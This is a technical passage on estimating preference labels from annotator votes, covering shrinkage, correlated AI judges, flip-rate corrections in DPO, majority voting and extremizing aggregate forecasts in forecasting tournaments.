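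Even three votes per pair leave the prior partly unknown. Tian and colleagues show that t votes per item are enough to identify only the first t moments of the distribution of true shares (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^t). For example, suppose every true share is equally likely in one dataset, while in another two thirds of the pairs split evenly and the rest are unanimous, half for A and half for B. With three votes per pair, both datasets produce zero, one, two and three votes for A equally often, yet the best label for a two-to-one vote is 0.60 in the first and 0.50 in the second. Adding more pairs with three votes each would not help distinguish the datasets, but a few pairs with ten votes each would begin to show the difference.

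### Correlated votes

The calculations so far treat each vote as a separate draw from the population. Annotators who attended the same training session or work from the same flawed guideline may depart from the population's view together. If every two votes on a pair have correlation r, the variance of their average is 1+(n−1)r times what it would be for independent votes. The effective number of votes is therefore:

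effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Ten votes with a correlation of r = 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent votes, and no number of votes at that correlation can count as more than 5. Using 3.6 instead of 10 in the shrinkage formula, with the share still 0.70 and c still 1, lowers the label from 0.67 to 0.63.

Satopää and colleagues use an effective group size for forecasters that has the same form, with overlapping information in place of r. Forecasts should be extremized less when information overlaps more, and shares should be shrunk more when correlation is higher, so dependence makes the appropriate label less extreme in both theories.

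Correlation also makes the estimate of c too low, because annotators who err together disagree less often. If the correct value of c is 1 and r is 0.2, the disagreement-based formula gives 0.57. A unanimous share from three votes is then shrunk to 0.86, when it should be shrunk to about 0.76.

Most measurements of r on preference data concern AI judges, which are language models that developers use in place of human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, against reference answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations for labeling products in online shops.

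| Panel of AI judges | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Seven families, preference pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

More accurate models are not more independent judges. The three frontier models were each right on 91% to 93% of the preference pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Choosing judges from different developers reduces the correlation only sometimes. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier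 judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company.

An effective number of votes measures variance, not accuracy. On the same 400 preference pairs, five small models counted as 2.8 votes and their majority was right 71% of the time, while the three frontier models counted as 1.4 and were right 93% of the time. The effective number also depends on which correlation is used. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges, rather than between their errors, and good judges' scores should correlate because some responses are better than others.

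Even error correlations overstate how much information is lost when the target is a population's share. Independent voters often miss the majority answer on a pair that splits the population 55 to 45 but rarely miss it on an easy pair, so their errors correlate across the dataset even though nobody influenced anyone. Kohli simulated ten independent human votes per item and found that, measured by error correlation, they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This is equivalent to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 from item difficulty alone, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among the AI judges on the same items. For estimating the share, the simulated votes still count as ten.

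Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid this problem by measuring error against the human vote share itself. They found that 32 AI judges estimate that share as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 independent human votes on three language tasks, and 1.5 on judging whether comments were toxic. On the language tasks, they project that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the figure above about 4. The figures are low partly because the AI judges are correlated with one another and partly because they differ systematically from the people whose votes they stand in for.

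### Errors that shrinking leaves in place

Shrinking corrects sampling error, the chance difference between the few people who voted and the population they came from. It doesn't correct flipped votes, where annotators enter the opposite of their judgment. Flipped votes pull a lopsided share toward one half however many people vote, and shrinking moves it further in that direction. If annotators flip votes at a rate f, subtracting f from the share and dividing by 1−2f undoes the flips, which moves the share away from one half. A developer may need both corrections. For seven votes of ten, shrinking gives 0.67, and undoing a 10% flip rate then brings the share back to about 0.7.

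Shrinking also doesn't make annotators representative. If 70% of the people a developer can hire prefer A, but only half of the model's users do, a thousand of the annotators' votes will still yield a label of about 0.70. Collecting more votes reduces the influence of the prior without reducing the recruitment bias. Correcting that bias requires recruiting different people or reweighting the votes using known differences between the annotators and the users.

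Shrinking a vote share does not turn it into the probability that an answer is correct, and the gap between the two grows with more votes. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A, the estimated share is 0.70, but if each annotator independently finds the right answer 60% of the time, the odds that A is correct are more than ten million to one.

Methods built to find the correct answer do badly at estimating shares. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator is wrong. Kohli tested it on safety ratings of conversations that each had more than 100 annotators. It gave its chosen label a probability above 99% in 98% of the conversations. With ten votes per conversation, its labels had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full group's shares, compared with 0.32 for the raw vote shares.

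## Theory: how training responds to a corrected label

If the prior is right, a shrunk vote share is the best estimate for a pair considered alone. But developers fit one model to thousands of pairs, and training averages out the errors in individual labels when enough pairs resemble one another. A developer who also shrinks every label may therefore correct for the same errors twice.

### Averaging inside the loss

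Reward models and DPO both learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss. If t is the label and p is the model's probability that annotators prefer A, the loss on one pair is:

loss = −t × log(p) − (1−t) × log(1−p)

The loss is linear in t. If the model gives ten pairs the same p, seven labeled 1 and three labeled 0 therefore have the same total loss as ten labeled 0.70, whatever p is. Each pair pushes the score gap by t − p, so these pushes sum to zero when p equals the average label, 0.70.

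This is why single votes on many similar pairs can replace vote shares, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true share. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) explain that a raw vote gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the true share would produce, where the gradient is the direction in which training changes the model's weights.

Shrunk labels lose this property. With three votes and one imaginary vote added to each side (c = 1), pairs with a true share of 0.90 have an average label of 0.74. A model trained on many such pairs learns to predict 0.74, with a score gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because their labels are too low by the same amount on average.

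The shrunk share is the best estimate given only the votes and the prior, but the model's input also includes the responses. If raters prefer responses that answer the question to evasive ones nine times in ten, a model trained on raw votes can learn this pattern, and shrinking the labels toward one half only weakens it.

Raw votes often need only a small number of similar pairs to become more accurate than shrunk ones. Suppose training in effect pools M pairs with the same true share θ and three votes each. The squared error of the raw average is θ(1−θ)/(3M), which falls toward zero as M grows, while the bias from shrinking remains. With c = 1, the two methods are equally accurate at M = 32 if the true share is 0.60 and at M = 7 if it is 0.70. With more pairs, raw votes are more accurate, and at a true share of 0.90 they are more accurate even for a single pair. However, nobody knows how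 many pairs a language model effectively pools.

### Models that fit pairs one at a time

Pooling fails for a pair when the data contains no others like it, or when a large model makes enough passes over the data to memorize it. Labels on other pairs then don't offset a hard label. The loss on a label of 1 keeps falling as the score gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The first option is compared with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap between the first two scores. The single comparison has a 0.73 probability of favoring the first option, in which case the fitted gap between the first and third scores goes to plus infinity. If it favors the third option instead, the gap goes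 to minus infinity, and a model trained to seek the highest score would choose the third option, whose true score is 0.

Zhu and colleagues use the example to explain why a reward model's loss on new data can worsen after one pass through the training set, as Ouyang and colleagues had observed. Cho and colleagues describe the same runaway gap in DPO and consider it one reason training often becomes unstable over several passes.

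A soft label keeps the gap from growing without limit, because its log odds are finite. With c = 1, a single vote becomes a label of 2/3, so the gap in the example stops at 0.69 or −0.69. The third option still comes out ahead 27% of the time, but by a limited margin. Zhu and colleagues' method uses soft labels without counting votes. After each pass through the data, it moves the labels toward the model's current predictions, so the model learns from pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores those with few.

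Another remedy is to change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the score gap. Cho and colleagues adapt it to vote shares by making the target gap proportional to 2t − 1. Raising a label from 0.70 to 0.81 then widens the target gap by a factor of 1.55 instead of 1.73, and even a unanimous label has a finite target.

Huang and colleagues ask how much smoothing would bring the gradient from one vote closest to the true gradient. If the true share of votes for A is p, the smoothing that minimizes the squared error is 2p(1−p). When p is 0.70, the smoothing is 0.42, so a vote for A becomes a label of 0.58 and a vote for B becomes 0.42. This lowers the label's mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.034. Over many votes, however, these labels average 0.53 instead of 0.70, which nearly erases the preference.

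Huang and colleagues propose a somewhat milder method. It sets the smoothing by how often the model's predictions disagree with the votes, and in theory the model settles at 0.58 for a true share of 0.70 and at 0.82 for 0.90. In their simulations, which used 50 examples for 20 parameters and 1,000 examples for 200 or 500 parameters, smoothing each label by the smaller of p and 1−p gave a lower average test loss than raw labels. With so few examples per parameter, errors had little chance to average out. The simulations also set the smoothing using the true value of p, which no developer knows.

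### Extremizing before and after training

Majority voting extremizes because the more popular response wins more often in the labels than in individual votes. If 70% of a population prefers A, the majority label is A 78% of the time with three votes and 90% of the time with nine. A model trained on many such labels learns to give A a probability of 0.78 or 0.90. The table also gives the log-odds multiplier that would have the same effect.

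| True share | Majority of three | Equivalent factor | Majority of nine | Equivalent factor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 0.999 | 3.2 |

Extremizing the vote shares themselves has much less effect when each pair has few votes. With one vote per pair it has none, because the labels are already 0 or 1. With three votes, a factor of 1.73 changes only the split decisions, turning 0.67 into 0.77. If the true share is 0.70, the average label then rises to 0.73, whereas applying the same factor to the true share gives 0.81. To reach 0.81, the developer has to train on the raw votes, so that the reward model learns their average, and then multiply the model's scores by 1.73.

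That multiplication is equivalent to a change in a familiar setting. When developers train the main model against a reward model, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Multiplying every score by 1.73 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.73. A developer could therefore adjust β instead of extremizing every label away from one half by the same factor. A factor that varies between pairs, because some have more votes or more reliable annotators, does change which responses the model favors.

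In DPO, β also determines how far a label can move the model. If β is 0.1, fitting a label of 0.70 exactly multiplies the starting model's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 4,800. Fitting the extremized label of 0.81 multiplies the ratio by about 2.3 million.

### All the votes or only the majority

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what a developer loses by discarding minority votes. In their model, which they last revised in October 2026, each example is a list of numerical features x, and m labelers independently give it a yes-or-no label. In the basic version, each says yes with probability:

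P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨θ*, x⟩))

The term ⟨θ*, x⟩ is a sum of the features weighted by the true weights θ*, and it plays the same role as the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. Cheng and colleagues compare a logistic regression that uses every vote with one that uses only the majority verdict on each example. They measure error in the direction of the fitted weights, which determines which answer the model favors, and error in their length, which determines how confident the model is.

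With normally distributed features and enough examples, both methods find the right direction. Using every vote also gives the right length. Majority labels make the weights, and hence the scores, too large by a factor of about 0.91√m when m is large. For nine labelers this is 2.7, in line with the table above.

Majority labels also give a less precise estimate of the direction. With m votes per example, the estimate's variance falls as 1/m when training uses all the votes, but only as 1/√m when it uses majority labels. The difference comes from examples on which labelers are closely divided, which are the most informative about the direction. When nearly everyone agrees, a small change in the weights would hardly alter the labels. Majority voting makes the label nearly certain even on moderately close examples, so only those with a true share within about 1/√m of one half remain informative.

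The loss is small if labelers are almost evenly divided on most examples, since majority labels are then nearly as informative as all the votes. If close examples are very rare, the fit becomes less stable as labelers are added, because the majority labels become almost perfectly separable. When labels are perfectly separable, some set of weights predicts every one of them, and the scores can grow without limit, as with a single hard label.

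Majority labels have an advantage when the assumed formula for the labelers' votes is wrong. For example, if everyone enters a tenth of their votes backward, the chance that they choose an obvious winner levels off at 0.90, while the logistic curve continues toward 1. Adding labelers then eventually stops improving the direction estimated from all the votes. The variance of the direction estimated from majority labels keeps falling as 1/√m, where m is the number of labelers, as long as each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong. This is a good reason to use majority labels when the annotators' behavior is hard to model, although the scores are still inflated.

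A developer can't undo that inflation using majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of weight length, number of labelers and voting curve can produce identical majority data, so a developer has to know the number of labelers and the curve to recover the right length. A developer who has kept the individual votes can estimate each labeler's reliability and use it in the fit. If those estimates are accurate, the variance again falls as 1/m.

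They tested these predictions on three sets of images:

- BlueBirds has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Cheng and colleagues reduced each image to 25 features and repeated the comparison 100 times, using between 1 and 35 labelers. More labelers improved accuracy with both methods, but using all the votes gave better accuracy and calibration than using the majority.
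- CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images in ten classes, with about 50 labels each. The team turned it into ten yes-or-no problems. Over 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and on the full set the two methods barely differed. On 441 images where at most 90% of labelers agreed, using all the votes was again better.
- The third test drew artificial votes for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 from a neural network's probabilities, with adjustable accuracy. Using all the votes beat majority voting. It also beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD, a similar method that estimates both the labelers' ability and the difficulty of each image. With both methods, training on the estimated probabilities gave lower error than training on the single most likely label.

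The first two tests scored the models against the labelers' votes, so they measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether it identifies the bird correctly. In the third, the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the votes, which favors using all of them. Majority labels did not perform best in any of the tests, so the case for their robustness remains theoretical. The theory also assumes many more examples than parameters. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that in high-dimensional problems the data often become separable, and their formulas then no longer apply.

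### Correcting for flipped votes

Flipped votes don't cancel out in training as sampling errors do, because they shift the average label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, express the observed share q in terms of the true share p and the flip rate e. It consists of votes for A that annotators recorded correctly and votes for B that they recorded as A:

q = (1−e)p + e(1−p) = p(1−2e) + e

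Solving for p gives the correction described earlier:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

Undoing flips at a rate of 0.1 turns a share of 0.70 into 0.75. At a flip rate of e, undoing the flips divides the share's distance from one half by 1−2e, while shrinking a share from n votes multiplies that distance by n/(n+2c). The two adjustments therefore nearly cancel for seven votes out of ten. They cancel exactly when e = c/(n+2c), which with c = 1 is a flip rate of 8.3% for ten votes and 20% for three.

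This cancellation is useful for estimating one pair's share, but less so for training. A flexible model with many similar pairs already averages out the sampling error that shrinking is meant to correct, so only the flips still need correcting. For such a model, the best target in the example is 0.75, which is more extreme than the raw share.

The hard part is knowing the flip rate, e. An observed share of 0.70 could come from a population split 75 to 25 with a flip rate of 10%, or from a unanimous population with a flip rate of 30%. If a plainly worse response gets only 4% of the votes, the flip rate on such obvious pairs can't exceed 4%, though it may be higher on pairs that take more effort to judge.

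### Opposite targets from the same flip rate

Two variants of DPO take the same flip rate and move the label in opposite directions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive both and credit the first, conservative DPO, to Mitchell (2023). Suppose the recorded choice is A. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss for that record, −log(p), and L(B) the loss if the record had been B, −log(1−p). The two losses are:

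conservative loss = (1−e) × L(A) + e × L(B)

robust loss = [(1−e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1−2e)

With a flip rate of 0.1, the conservative loss is cross-entropy with a label of 0.9 instead of 1. The robust loss puts a weight of 1.125 on the recorded choice and −0.125 on the other, which is equivalent to a label of 1.125. The correction for flipped votes gives the same label for a share of 1. No probability can be 1.125, but training can still use this label because the loss is linear in the label.

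If the population splits 75 to 25 and annotators flip 10% of their votes, training on many similar pairs leads to these results:

| Loss | Label if the record is A | Label if the record is B | Where the model settles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Robust DPO | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.75 |

The conservative label is reasonable for a single pair. If annotators flip a tenth of their votes and neither response was favored beforehand, the recorded winner is 90% likely to be the better response. Across many similar pairs in which A is truly better, however, a tenth of the records already favor B, so hard labels for A average 0.90 without any smoothing. Conservative labels average 0.82 because smoothing applies the flip rate a second time. Robust labels average 1.00, the same as if every vote had been recorded correctly.

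The losses also differ in how hard they push the model on a single record. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, plain DPO pushes with a strength of 1−p. Conservative DPO subtracts e from this, and robust DPO adds e/(1−2e). At p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the strengths are 0.1 for plain DPO, 0 for conservative DPO and 0.225 for robust DPO. Conservative DPO therefore stops raising p at 0.9 and lowers it if it goes higher. Robust DPO still pushes with a strength of 0.125 as p approaches 1, and only opposing records on similar pairs can balance it. If a model memorizes pairs one at a time, nothing balances this push and the robust loss can fall without limit, so the conservative label is safer.

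Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the robust loss equals the clean DPO loss on average, while the plain and conservative losses do not. The correction makes training noisier, so by their bounds it needs about 1/(1−2e)² times as many comparisons as training on clean data, where e is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The analysis also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. A developer who overestimates it treats real disagreement as error. If a population splits 90 to 10 with no flips and the developer assumes a 20% flip rate, the target becomes 0.70/0.60, or 1.17, so the score gap again grows without limit. Tests on language models have given mixed results for both losses.

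Xu and colleagues leave the label unchanged and adjust the model's prediction to account for flips. Their loss, −log((1−e)p + e(1−p)), is the negative log of the probability that a flip-prone annotator would have produced the record. With enough data and the right flip rate, its minimum is at the true share, like that of the robust loss, but it can't fall below −log(1−e). It also gives less weight to records that contradict a confident model. With a flip rate of 0.1, a record that the model gives a probability of 0.05 has a push of 0.27, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO and 1.08 in robust DPO.

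Xu and colleagues also let the flip rate vary between pairs. They predict it from the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the model assigns to them and the gap between their scores. This is more realistic than a single rate, but it makes flips harder to tell from real disagreement. They prove that training finds the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and the right flip rates if the preferences are accurate. Neither proof guarantees that a developer can learn both from the same single votes.

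Research on label smoothing gives a rule for choosing between the inward and outward corrections. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allow the smoothing rate r to be negative. With two options, the recorded choice has a label of 1 − r/2, so a positive r moves it inward and a negative r moves it outward. If r* is the rate that would work best on clean labels, the best rate on labels with a flip rate of e is:

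r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

If clean labels need no smoothing and the flip rate is 0.1, r is −0.25 and the label is 1.125, as in robust DPO. If clean labels would work best at r* = 0.2, perhaps because the model overfits, then at the same flip rate the smoothing and the correction for flips cancel, and the developer should use plain hard labels. The correction is inward when the flip rate is below r*/2 and outward when it is above.

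Wei and colleagues tested the rule by randomly flipping labels in standard datasets. On the Waveform dataset, clean labels needed almost no smoothing. With 10% of the labels flipped, the recommended rate of −0.25 gave a loss of 0.198, close to the 0.180 from clean labels without smoothing. On clean labels, where there were no flips to correct, the same rate drove the loss down to −36.8. On the Splice dataset, strong positive smoothing gave the best accuracy with clean labels, 98.0%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the same smoothing gave 76.0%, compared with 80.6% for hard labels and 84.5% for strong negative smoothing.

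Their results on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain by label noise alone. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 77.4% with strong negative smoothing, 75.3% with hard labels and 73.2% with strong positive smoothing, the order expected from the rule. With 20% wrong, accuracy was 88.9% with strong smoothing in either direction and 85.1% with hard labels. The inward correction evidently helped training in some way other than by making the labels more accurate. Since accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, the tie doesn't show which correction gave better probabilities.

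## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments score the probabilities forecasters give, not just which outcome they consider more likely. Because the outcomes eventually become known, tournaments are the most direct test available of extremizing.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, sponsored four geopolitical forecasting tournaments and supported five university teams that looked for better ways to collect and combine forecasts. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. For one question from September 2011, forecasters predicted who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. IARPA measured success by the Brier score.

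Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared four ways for people to work together, using more than 2,000 forecasters. Teams and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, consistently beat averages of individual forecasts. Averages do worse partly because people rarely update their forecasts. One question drew 1,669 forecasts from 522 people over five months, or about three each. *Probability aggregation in time-series* treats this infrequent updating as a main difficulty of the data, because an average taken on any day includes many forecasts made before the latest news.

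Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, improved on the average by averaging the forecasts in log odds and multiplying the result by a single factor. Using data from over 1,300 experts, they found that geopolitical forecasts needed extremizing, and the confidence interval for their factor includes 1.73. They argue that a one-parameter formula is hard to overfit. Even so, a factor that researchers choose after seeing the outcomes will look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

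Turner and colleagues (2014) add a constant τ to the usual log-odds formula:

log(q/(1−q)) = d × log(p/(1−p)) + τ

When d is above 1, this amounts to extremizing from a base rate whose log odds are −τ/(d−1). Fitting both τ and d to outcomes therefore estimates the base rate as well as the extremizing factor. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, credit Mellers and colleagues (2014) with showing that the version without τ improves calibration on geopolitical events. They also cite Atanasov and colleagues' (2017) comparison of prediction markets with forecaster polls as evidence that such formulas usually make combined forecasts more accurate.

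*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customized ones that need data on past performance. Extremizing can be either. Anyone can apply the theoretical factor of 1.73 to a new group without such data, but fitting a factor requires a record of resolved questions.

### Teams and top forecasters

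Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use shared information to explain why elite teams needed little or no extremizing. Skill alone may not reduce the need for extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares members of the public with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on 498 questions from ForecastBench. This benchmark draws yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from public data such as economic statistics.

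About 49 members of the public answered each question. The mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1586, and the median had 0.1451. About eight superforecasters answered each question, and their mean and median scored 0.1123 and 0.1110. The gap between mean and median was about ten times as large for the public. This is consistent with superforecasters making smaller random errors, since random error harms the mean more than the median.

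Yet the superforecasters' combined forecasts did best when extremized by a factor of 1.72. This is close to the 1.60 that Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives for eight forecasters whose overlap in information is unknown. Alur and colleagues fitted 1.72 to the same questions they scored it on, so the best factor for new questions might be smaller.

### The 1.73 factor on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, provides a larger test of Neyman and Roughgarden's formula. About four fifths of its yes-or-no questions have 34 to 188 forecasters, and the formula gives factors of 1.70 to 1.73 for groups of that size. The table shows Brier scores on 899 resolved questions, with the formula applied in log odds.

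| Method | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 0.36 | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Extremizing away from one half lowered the score by 0.004 or 0.005. Moving the reference point to 0.36, the fraction of these questions that resolved "yes", lowered it by about the same amount again. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped considerably more than either change. The best constant factor in hindsight, about 1.55, scored no better than the formula.

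The new reference point reverses the direction of the correction for averages between 0.36 and 0.50. The scores in the last row are slightly better than they would have been in practice, because nobody could have known the exact rate of 0.36 until the questions resolved.

A more serious objection to applying these results to new questions is that Metaculus forecasters have become better calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards. A factor fitted to the whole record therefore mostly corrects underconfidence that has since largely disappeared. Unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight, so a gain on old questions is weak evidence that the community forecast still needs correcting. Metaculus also shows forecasters the community forecast, which gives them shared information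 and weakens the case for extremizing.

A fairer test is to fit the extremizing factor to the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, this method scored almost the same as the median and the plain mean of log odds, though marginally better than both. Extremizing apparently made little difference once the underconfidence had faded.

### When the average should move inward

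If the right correction varies from question to question, a single factor will push some averages the wrong way. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, developed a method that can move an average toward or away from the base rate. It transforms each forecast, for instance into log odds, and combines the results using Bayesian principles and the base rate. On several public datasets, the method performed well and moved the average toward the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases.

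It did so much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call bracketing. The formula for separate evidence, which multiplies the forecasters' odds and divides out the prior, shows how this can happen. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and two forecasters put the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.20 and 0.15. Their average is 0.175, but both have found evidence of rain, which together justifies 0.28. If the forecasts are 0.20 and 0.05, the average is 0.125. The evidence conflicts and nearly cancels out, so the combined probability is 0.106, closer to the base rate than the average is.

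When the base rate is one half, as it is for most preference pairs, this formula never moves the average of two forecasts toward one half. With three forecasts it can, though the change is often small. For example, forecasts of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.16 average 0.52, and the formula combines them to 0.51. Disagreement among annotators who state probabilities is therefore a reason to extremize their average less, but not necessarily to shrink it.

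The method moved the average inward 18% to 73% of the time, but this range doesn't measure how often the move brought the average closer to the outcome. It does show that a method designed to choose between extremizing and shrinking will often shrink, even though averages of calibrated forecasts are not extreme enough overall.

### Estimating a shared prior

People may share a mistaken starting point, or prior, that cannot be learned from historical rates. For example, many people who know little about Florida would guess that Jacksonville, its largest city, is the capital. Peker and Wilkening estimate this shared prior by asking each person for the probability that a statement is true and for a prediction of the average probability that other people will give.

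Suppose everyone starts at 0.80 and then receives some private evidence. If the statement is true, the average forecast will be 0.85, and if it is false, 0.60. Someone who gives the statement a probability of P should predict the average of the others' forecasts as follows:

predicted average = 0.85 × P + 0.60 × (1−P) = 0.60 + 0.25 × P

A person whose own forecast is 0.90 predicts that others will average 0.825, and a person at 0.60 predicts 0.75. A person's own forecast and their prediction for others are equal only at 0.80, the shared prior. A researcher who doesn't know the prior can find it by fitting a straight line to people's answers and locating the point where the two are equal. For a line with intercept a and slope b, this point is a/(1−b), or here 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. The method assumes that evidence moves the average forecast the same fraction of the way from the prior to the right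 answer whether the statement is true or false.

If the statement is false, the average is 0.60. Extremizing this average away from 0.50 by a factor of 3 raises it to 0.77, further from the truth, while extremizing it away from 0.80 by the same factor lowers it to 0.17.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 910 tasks with known answers, with about 80 to 100 participants each. Topics included science, US state capitals, artwork prices and American football trivia. These are quiz questions rather than predictions of future events, but they show how common a shared bias can be. Average forecasts were above one half for 416 of the 437 true statements and for 263 of the 473 false ones. Extremizing from one half would therefore move 284 averages, or 31%, in the wrong direction.

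Using the estimated prior reduced the number of wrong moves to 207, or 23%. The improvement came entirely from false statements, where wrong moves fell from 263 to 40. For true statements they rose from 21 to 167, because the estimated prior was often above the average even when the statement was true. Extremizing from the estimated prior still gave better calibrated probabilities than extremizing from one half. It worked best with factors of 3 and 3.5, the largest that Peker and Wilkening tried.

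Developers could ask annotators for similar predictions. If annotators all start with a preference for longer responses, which randomizing the order doesn't prevent, a seven-to-three vote for the longer response may be weaker support than they expected, and thus evidence against it. However, the method as tested needs stated probabilities, and Peker and Wilkening could check it only because every statement had a known answer.

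### AI forecasters

Researchers can repeat these tests with forecasting systems built on language models, generating as many forecasts per question as their budget allows. The AIA Forecaster, from Bridgewater AIA Labs, runs a model ten times on each question, with a separate web search each time. Alur and colleagues find that language models hedge, often answering 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85, and suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. Moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.85 requires multiplying its log-odds by about 4.3.

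On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. Averaging the runs in log odds and multiplying the result by 1.73 lowered the score to 0.1085. The biggest gains came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The full system, which also uses another model to resolve disagreements between runs, scored 0.1076 after rescaling. A factor of 2.27 would have given the full system its best score, but Alur and colleagues kept 1.73 to avoid overfitting.

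A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier study, found the opposite. Applying a factor of 1.73 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| ForecastBench questions | 498 | 1,587 |
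| Release of questions | July 2024 | May to July 2026 |
| Brier score, one run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score, mean of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Brier score after rescaling by 1.73 | 0.1085 (ten runs) | 0.1542 (one run) |

The clearest difference is that Alur and colleagues rescaled an average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues rescaled single runs. One passage in the study by Yuan and colleagues describes the rescaled forecasts as ensemble means, but its formula and scores match single runs. Extremizing a single run magnifies its random error, most of which averaging would remove. For forecasts near one half, multiplying the log odds by 1.73 roughly triples the variance of the error.

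GPT-5.1's forecasts also varied more from run to run than the AIA Forecaster's. Averaging ten runs lowers the expected Brier score by nine tenths of the variance between runs, so the gains from averaging imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and 0.07 for the AIA Forecaster. Yuan and colleagues don't report a score for the rescaled ten-run average, which would show how much of the harm came from this random error.

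Researchers tested shrinking by generating several related questions for each question, such as its opposite, and moving the forecast toward the group's average forecast. This lowered the Brier score by 0.9%, or by 1.6% when they made larger adjustments to forecasts that varied more between runs. Doing the same in log odds raised the score by 2.3%. Averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.6%, so collecting more forecasts worked much better than adjusting a single forecast. These results don't show what shrinking toward one half would do, because each group of questions had a different reference point.

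The mix of questions may also explain some of the difference. Prediction markets supplied 76 of the 498 questions in the earlier test, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave market questions half the weight in their score. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics. Adjusting both sets of forecasts by the same factor would make one of them worse.

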